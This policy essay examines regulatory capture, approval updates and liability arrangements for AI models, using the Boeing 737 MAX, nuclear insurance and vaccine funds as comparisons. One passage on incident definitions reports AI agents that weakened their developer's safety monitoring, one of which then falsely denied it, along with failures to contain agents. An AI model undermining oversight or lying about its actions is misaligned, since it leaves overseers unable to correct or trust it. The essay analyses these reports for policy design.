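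OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would have CAISI, the federal evaluator, work with developers, academics and other agencies on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Developers would also supply measurements. Khan (2026) critiques the blueprint in a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, warning that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime."

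Khan is right about the danger, though Congress hasn't enacted the blueprint, and it would give CAISI the final say over its methods. The blueprint shows that a developer wants a process in which developers would have a lot of influence, but we can only guess whether they would use that influence to weaken the tests.

The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for regulatory capture, because the bill itself sets the main standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Under Secretary could also raise the spending and computing thresholds at which the law applies. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Higher thresholds may make sense as computing gets cheaper, but a developer that wants an exemption could ask the Under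 Secretary to raise them, while a consumer group that wants wider coverage would apparently have to persuade Congress.

### Who supplies the experts and the data

An agency that evaluates advanced models needs people who have worked on them, and most of those people have worked for developers. Khan therefore considers a revolving door between the agency and the companies almost unavoidable. In its blueprint, OpenAI suggests temporary "tours of duty" in government for AI researchers and engineers but doesn't propose a cooling-off period afterwards.

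An engineer who leaves Marlow to spend 18 months at the agency and expects to go back might treat Marlow leniently without deciding to. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that this happened. They compare such cases to a murder in which the victim's son had argued with him days earlier. The argument is a good reason to investigate the son, but it is not enough to convict him.

Developers could also benefit from a weak agency without influencing anyone inside it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. The fewer staff CAISI had, the more often it would miss the deadline. Khan instead suggests a limited extension of the deadline, which would remove developers' reason to welcome delay.

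Officials can also be lax for their own reasons. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts that the Commerce Department would treat AI oversight as a priority, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of safety concerns. If Lutnick reached that view independently of industry, weak enforcement would be a policy failure but not capture. Bullock still wants Congress to build the department's expertise now, so that a more committed official could use it later.

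### Who can afford approval

A strict standard can serve the industry's interests, just as a lax one can. Suppose a safety case and its review cost $3m. That is 0.1% of sales for a developer that sells $3bn a year, and 20% for a start-up that sells $15m. If hospitals and pharmacies will buy only approved models, the larger company may want approval to be expensive, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford it.

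The economist Sam Peltzman has pointed out that regulation in other industries can favour large firms. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis led many smaller banks to leave the market (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

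However, small companies sometimes do better in politics than in the market. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%. Legislators have also tried to spare small AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers that have spent at least $10bn on AI must hire a licensed auditor. Khan worries about the company just below such a threshold, which would face a large new cost just as it tried to compete with the leaders.

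Anthropic and the White House have argued about regulatory capture. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of advanced models and a government power to block their release, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that the government should also be able to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

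The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford those rules more easily than a newcomer could. But the plan would also restrain Anthropic, which might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No legislature has adopted the plan, so there is no rule yet to capture. Sacks's remark, like Olney's letter, is a prediction, and it would look much stronger if the final rules put heavy costs on small companies whose models weren't dangerous.

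### Who lobbies for the shield

Fathom sponsored SB 813 while hoping to become one of the certifiers the bill would create. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify. At that stage, the bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier and forbade changes to a certifier's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry.

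That documented conflict of interest was serious, but it doesn't show that AI developers captured the bill. Fathom, a non-profit, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. The technology trade groups opposed SB 813, partly because they thought it would exclude industry from the certifiers. The committee got the bill's author to accept conflict-of-interest rules covering certifiers' boards and donors, and the legislature later removed the legal protection.

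One could instead see the certifiers as an industry and Fathom as trying to write its rules. Fathom's staff list includes a vice president for "AI Assurance Provider Services", so it still seems interested in that market. But nothing in the final law reserves work for Fathom. A legislature could easily address the suspicion by barring a bill's sponsor from seeking accreditation under it for, say, five years.

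Developers have a more direct interest in the liability shield itself. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, a news article reproduced by Sen. McNerney's office, Dean Ball called a federal standard shielding developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. The industry hasn't yet united behind one. Its trade groups fought SB 813 when the bill's shield was strongest, and OpenAI disowned the Illinois shield within weeks of backing the bill that contained it.

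### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented recent case of a regulator relying too much on a company is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) reliance on Boeing. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed and to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

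The officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know that Boeing had extended MCAS. Boeing had good reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of it.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157 people.

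An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents after changing the design. The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

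The committee also found that the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not always done so. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

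In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5bn, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

#### Was it capture?

The committee's other findings fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture better than the deception does, because FAA managers repeatedly overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, and Boeing had asked for those decisions. In one case, FAA specialists warned that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but their managers sided with Boeing, which didn't want to change the design. The deception alone wasn't capture in this sense, because a company that hides a fact from a regulator defeats the regulator's purpose without changing that purpose.

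Boeing also lobbied for a 2018 law that gave manufacturers a larger role in certification. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, so the law can't have affected its approval, though critics often cite it as a cause of the crashes.

#### What changed

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve each employee who acts for it. The law also lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with those employees, and it set up an expert panel to review the manufacturers.

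In January 2024 the cover over an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. The next month an expert panel reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1m, partly because another employee had pressed one of them to sign off a MAX that didn't meet the standards. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the agency had taken over in 2019.

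An outside auditor such as Northgate would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. But Marlow could still expand what its model does without updating the description in its safety case, as Boeing did with MCAS, and an agency that never examined models itself would be slow to notice.

### When the captured standard also binds the courts

The FAA's certificate didn't stop the victims' families from suing. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian crash. If certification had been an affirmative defence, the families would have had to show that an exception applied, for instance by proving that Boeing had misled the FAA. That exception wouldn't help where the regulator knew about a danger and accepted it under pressure, as the FAA did with the rudder cables.

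A liability shield makes capture more harmful. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand could hold the tug owners liable for not fitting radios even though nearly the whole industry had failed to fit them. If an agency had approved tugs without radios, and approval had been a complete defence, the barge owners would have lost their case.

A shield also makes capture more profitable. Under ordinary liability, the developer in the earlier example that could pay for a $2bn disaster would buy both precautions, so it would gain nothing by persuading the agency to drop the second from the standard. With a shield, it would save the $5m that the second precaution costs.

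If approved models have full immunity, a developer that persuades the agency to weaken the standard saves $5m. The chance of disaster rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, which adds $6m of expected harm, all borne by the victims. Legislators who create a liability shield should therefore expect more lobbying over the standard. A presumption of care that a jury can reject reduces the reward for that lobbying, because the developer might still have to pay.

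### Would private bodies resist capture better?

Supporters of private auditing can fairly reply that government regulators are captured too, even one with decades of experience like the FAA. If a single agency writes the only standard, an industry only has to win over that agency, whereas competing private bodies might expose each other's mistakes. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate organisations, which would prevent the arrangement Boeing had.

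If each private body writes its own standard and developers can choose among them, a developer needs only one lax body and doesn't have to capture the rest. Competition should work better when a public agency sets the acceptable level of risk and private bodies compete only over how to check that developers meet it. But the industry can then concentrate on capturing the agency again, so using private auditors doesn't eliminate the risk of capture.

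Another reply is that a standard written without industry would lack technical substance. The MAX case supports this, because part of the FAA's problem was that it knew too little about Boeing's software. An agency that didn't consult developers might set a limit that nobody could test, or miss a danger that every engineer at Marlow knew about. Khan agrees that some industry input is unavoidable. Developers should have to disclose what they know, but someone else should decide how much risk the public must accept.

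Khan also questions whether the government needs private auditors for the most advanced models. There are only about five leading developers, so officials could assess the models themselves, which might be quicker to arrange and harder to capture. That is a good argument for having officials assess catastrophic risks, but a much weaker one for having them assess products like the pharmacy assistant, because there could be thousands of them.

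### Safeguards

Seats for the public help only if the people in them can evaluate technical claims. SB 813's abandoned commission would have given workers and civil society one seat each. An amendment would have let legislative leaders, rather than the governor, fill those two seats, making it harder for one official to pack the commission. But an unpaid advocate would struggle to challenge a claim about failure rates from Marlow's engineers, so these members would also need a budget for their own experts.

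The easiest safeguard is probably for the agency to publish its reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to publish draft rules and take comments. Khan wants a similar process for any binding standard, along with published test methods and independent checks of those methods. The agency could also publish each developer's requests alongside what the agency finally adopted. If the limit moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 after a private meeting with Marlow, outsiders would then have some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require.

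Cooling-off periods are worth having. A two-year ban on representing a developer before the agency would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer, but it could also put off engineers who already take a large pay cut to work in government. A narrower rule would let them return to technical work as soon as they leave, but bar them from lobbying their former colleagues or, while in office, handling their old employer's case.

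The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly report from Congress's audit office. This is a good idea, and a yearly report could reveal gradual drift that no single decision would show. But the report covers the auditors and not the Under Secretary's office, which writes the rules the auditors apply, and the audit office can only make recommendations. Congress could extend the review to the agency by adding one sentence to the bill, so that the report also covers whose proposals the agency adopted, where its staff came from and where they went next.

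## Keeping approval current and paying those who are harmed

Northgate approves one version of Marlow's pharmacy assistant for one use, on the evidence available at the time. Marlow will then update the model, the pharmacy chain will find new uses for it, and people will discover new ways round its safeguards. Any of these can make the safety case wrong while the approval is still in the register. A legislature has to decide when an outdated approval stops protecting the developer, and who pays for the injuries that a valid approval covers.

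### Approved in January, injured in May

Suppose the following happens in one year:

- In January, Northgate approves the assistant for 12 months. It can answer questions but can't order medicines.
- In March, Marlow moves the assistant to a newer model and lets it order repeat prescriptions.
- In April, the assistant orders a customer double her usual dose. A pharmacist notices. Marlow logs the error but doesn't tell Northgate.
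- In May, the assistant doubles Peter Lamb's heart medicine and nobody notices. He collapses and spends a month in hospital.
- In June, Northgate learns of both errors and withdraws its approval.

Under California's SB 813 as introduced, Marlow would have had a defence if the product was certified when Lamb was injured. The June withdrawal comes too late to help Lamb. His best argument is that Northgate never approved the product that injured him, because Marlow had changed it in March. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill let each certifier propose its own thresholds for which updates needed a new certificate. If Northgate had set a high threshold, Lamb would probably have lost.

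The defence should also depend on whether the approval was valid when the assistant placed the order, not when the injury occurred. If the date of injury is used, Marlow could have claimed the defence even if an uncertified assistant had ordered the wrong dose in December, as long as Lamb collapsed after the January approval.

Connecticut's pilot deals with updates more directly. Each IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change and suspending its verification if necessary, as Connecticut OLR explains. A material change can be a change to the model's training data, setting or intended use, so letting the assistant order medicines would almost certainly count. But the verification doesn't lapse automatically, so if Northgate hadn't suspended it by May, Marlow might still be able to mention it to Lamb's jury. The exception for developers that mislead their IVO might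 not help Lamb, because a court might not treat Marlow's silence about the April error as a misrepresentation.

The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophic risks and gives developers no protection from liability, but a state could copy its reporting procedure for everyday products. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding of adequate safety is no longer valid. New information can be grounds for that decision even if the model hasn't changed. This is useful because a safeguard that passed 30,000 tests in January could become useless in April if criminals publish a way round it.

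However, the seven days start when the auditor reaches its conclusion, not when the developer updates the model or something goes wrong. Northgate knew nothing until June, so it would have had nothing to report in May. Even after a prompt report, the process can take three weeks. If Northgate had reported on April 27, Marlow would have had until May 4 to reply, and Northgate up to another week to judge the reply. Marlow would then have had until May 18 to send its response and Northgate's opinion to the government. A safe harbour law would need to specify whether a developer is still protected during that time.

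### When protection should end

| Rule | Is Marlow protected when Lamb is injured in May? |
|---|---|
| Approval expires after 12 months | Yes |
| Approval lapses after a major update | No, not since March |
| A serious incident suspends approval | No, if the suspension is automatic; yes, if it waits for Northgate to act |
| Withholding important facts ends protection | No, because Marlow didn't report the April error |

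Automatic expiry is the easiest rule to apply because it requires no investigation, but it is too slow to work alone. If updates come almost weekly, as Ball described, a 12-month approval could cover about 50 versions.

Making approval lapse after an update would have helped Lamb, but it could discourage repairs. If Marlow would lose its protection by fixing the dosing fault, it might leave the fault alone until the next review. The law could let Marlow keep its protection for, say, 30 days after an urgent repair while Northgate checks the change. That exception should cover changes that tighten safeguards or remove abilities, but not the March update, which gave the assistant a new ability.

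Suspending approval after an incident requires a definition of "incident". Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint that a law on reporting cyber incidents, which Congress passed in 2022, still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later.

A recent example shows how difficult this would be for AI. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring is a critical safety incident if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens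 outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could argue that an agent that misunderstood its instructions wasn't being deceptive when it weakened the monitoring, and that it lied only afterwards.

If a safety case relies on monitoring to catch a misbehaving model, and the model has weakened the monitoring, the auditor should reopen the case whatever the model's reason. A careful developer already lists its safety case's defeaters, the facts that would invalidate its argument. If one of them turned out to be true, the law could suspend the approval until the auditor had reviewed the case again.

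Such suspensions might be common. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before August 24, 2026. Developers would resist a rule that removed all their protection for months after every such failure. A short suspension limited to the claims the incident affects would be easier to defend.

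Suspension also gives developers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose reporting the April error would cost Marlow $1m, but if it hid the error and anyone found out, it would lose its protection against $20m of claims. Marlow could expect to save money by hiding the error if the chance of discovery was below 5%. The penalty for withholding facts therefore has to be much larger than the cost of reporting them, and it should apply from the day Marlow should have reported. Lamb would also need access to Marlow's incident log before the judge ruled on the shield, since he may have no other way to learn about the error.

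A withdrawal shouldn't otherwise apply to earlier events. If Marlow had reported everything and Northgate had simply changed its mind in June, taking away Marlow's protection for May would recreate the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove.

### What insurers cover in 2026

If Marlow's protection had been valid, Lamb or his health insurer would have had to pay for his month in hospital, unless he could recover the money from the pharmacy chain. One way to protect people like him is to make developers carry liability insurance and let victims claim against it.

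Insurers can also make their customers safer. LawAI explains that an insurer profits when its policyholders have fewer accidents, so it encourages cheap precautions and watches for excessive risks. Car insurers do this with safety training and devices that track how people drive. An AI insurer could check Marlow's updates between Northgate's reviews. But as Weil and Arnold pointed out, there must be some liability to insure, so a duty to insure works much better with a limit on damages than with full immunity.

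But nobody sells enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50m, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

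Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the filing for its planned stock market listing, which acknowledged that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company's insurance already failed to fully cover its $1.5bn settlement of a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

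As AI Frontiers explains, insurers estimate risk from past losses, but AI has caused few losses that resemble the disasters they would have to cover. This makes the insurance hard to price. Catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme risks to investors, have the same problem.

The policies that do exist have terms that could leave victims unpaid:

- Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Marlow's March update could therefore have cost it its insurance as well as its approval. Others exclude systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models.
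- Policies for professional errors usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If Lamb sued two years later and Marlow had since closed, there might be no policy to pay him.
- An insurer may treat a company's statements about its safeguards as promises, and refuse to pay if they were untrue. If Marlow's safety case told the insurer that a pharmacist checked every order, and nobody checked Lamb's, he might get nothing.

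The last of these terms encourages honest safety cases, but it leaves the victim unpaid because of the developer's mistake. A law that requires insurance should make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer.

Compulsory insurance would also leave a gap when one fault causes losses at many companies at once. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists these correlated losses among the problems insurance doesn't solve, but argues that insurance still improves incentives for developers with little capital.

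### Leaving the deployer to pay

A legislature could protect Marlow and leave the pharmacy chain liable. The chain chose the assistant, can put a pharmacist between it and customers, and may be easier for Lamb to sue. But the chain can't repair the model and may not know that Marlow has changed it.

The chain's insurance may not help either. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the standard forms can remove cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions are optional, and the broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to avoid insurers that impose them. Still, a law that shifts AI losses to deployers now would place them on businesses whose insurers are trying to stop covering such losses.

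Contracts could shift some losses back to a company that the safe harbour protects. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. If Marlow had promised to indemnify the pharmacy chain, a shield against Lamb's claim wouldn't necessarily release Marlow from that promise, so the statute should specify whether it does.

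### Nuclear power: a cap with easier claims

American nuclear operators have had limited liability since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The money for victims comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes:

1. Each nuclear site carries $500m of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158m each. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds about $15bn.
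3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those payments brings the total to about $16.3bn.
4. Above that, Congress decides whether to provide more, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' total liability, but in return they must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. This makes each victim's claim easier to win, whereas an AI safe harbour gives the developer an extra defence.

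The insurance is cheap. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m for it in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, which licenses US reactors. The largest payout so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

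No accident has caused more damage to the public than the first layer covers, so the rest of the scheme is untested. Payment could also be slow, because operators owe at most $24.7m per reactor each year and collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. A very large accident could also exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn.

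The scheme does little to make operators pay for the accidents they cause. If one reactor caused $10bn of damage, its insurer would pay $500m and the 95 reactors would split the other $9.5bn, at $100m each. An operator with a single reactor would pay about 1% of the damage. It would still lose its reactor, and the NRC can enforce safety rules before an accident, so operators have other strong reasons to be careful. Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters value the assured compensation. Sharing the cost also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the safest operators pay as much per reactor as the rest.

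*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a federal backstop for AI losses, introduced in stages and modelled on Price-Anderson. The main difficulty is that Price-Anderson can spread the cost across 95 reactors, while there are only about five leading AI developers to share it.

### Vaccines: a fund instead of a lawsuit

In the 1980s, lawsuits over vaccine injuries left only one maker of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in the American market, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026). Congress responded by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. A tax on each dose funds the program, whose trust fund held $4.66bn in September 2025, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

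People who believe a vaccine injured them must first apply to the programme, where they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time, the programme usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. It typically pays their lawyers even if the claim fails.

By August 1, 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid about $5.6bn, of which roughly $5bn went to petitioners and most of the rest to lawyers. A decision takes two to three years on average. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

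A second programme, for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, shows that a compensation fund can offer injured people very little. Manufacturers have immunity, but claimants must meet a higher standard of proof and pay their own lawyers, and they can't appeal to a court. KFF reports that by March 2026 the programme had decided 7,423 claims and found 135 eligible, or 1.8%. Most of the awards it had paid were under $10,000. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, so the two programmes' success rates aren't a fair test of how generous each one is. But a legislature that offers immunity "with a compensation fund" could set up a programme like either of them.

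The 1986 programme was meant to keep manufacturers in business. It gives them little financial reason to make vaccines safer, because the tax depends on how many doses a company sells, not on how many injuries those doses cause. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore has to come from regulators. An AI fund paid for by a flat fee on protected developers would have the same weakness, but the fee could instead be higher for models that cause more injuries.

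A fund would suit Lamb, because its list of covered mistakes could include an assistant ordering the wrong dose. Someone whose bank password was stolen would find it harder to claim, because a list doesn't help a person who can't show that AI was involved. A fund designed for thousands of separate injuries could also run out of money after one disaster.

### Who pays for a $3bn loss?

Suppose a fault in Marlow's approved agent injures patients at 300 hospitals, and the patients' losses come to $3bn. Marlow has $500m of insurance and no other money that the patients could collect. Suppose also that the hospitals could pay half the losses if the law made them liable, and that for five years a fund has charged developers $200m a year and saved the money.

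| Arrangement | Marlow's insurer pays | Others pay | Patients are left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability for Marlow alone | $500m | Nothing | $2.5bn |
| Immunity and nothing else | Nothing | Nothing | $3bn |
| Immunity, with hospitals liable | Nothing | $1.5bn, from hospitals | $1.5bn |
| Immunity, with a fund | Nothing | $1bn, from the fund | $2bn |
| Compulsory insurance for the full loss | $3bn | Nothing | Nothing |
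| Cap of $500m, with public money above it | $500m | $2.5bn, from taxpayers | Nothing |
| Cap of $500m, with a developers' pool above it | $500m | $2.5bn, from four rivals | Nothing |

In the first row, the patients can prove their claims but still recover only a sixth of their losses, so keeping the right to sue isn't enough when the developer can't pay.

Compulsory insurance for the full loss would be the best arrangement if Marlow could buy it. To get $3bn of cover at Munich Re's limit, Marlow would need 60 separate policies, and the insurers would have to accept that one fault could trigger them all. A legislature that required that much cover in 2026 would probably, in effect, ban Marlow's product. If the legislature instead required as much cover as the market offers, as it does for nuclear sites, the amount should rise as the market grows.

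Public money pays the patients in full only if the government has promised it in advance. Under Price-Anderson's final layer, they would have to wait for Congress to vote. A free guarantee also leaves taxpayers with the worst losses while the developer keeps the profits. A company rich enough to pay the whole $3bn would then have less reason to prevent those losses. The government could at least charge developers for the guarantee, and charge more when auditors find weaknesses.

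Marlow is bankrupt and can't contribute to the pool, so the four other developers owe $625m each. That is a lot to pay for another company's mistake, and a disaster that hit several developers at once could exhaust the pool. But developers that might have to pay for Marlow's mistakes would have a strong reason to want its safety case reviewed properly.

The best of these arrangements for a safe harbour would combine a cap, a pool and easier claims. Marlow's own insurance would pay first. The other protected developers would pay next, and those whose audits had found more weaknesses would pay larger shares. The government would cover only what remained, for a fee. As in the nuclear scheme, patients would have to show that the agent had injured them but not that Marlow had been careless. Developers would still have a limit on what they could owe, which is much of what they want from a safe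 harbour.

A public agency, not the pool's members, should decide who can join. Otherwise the four larger developers could exclude Marlow because it is a competitor and claim it is too dangerous to insure.
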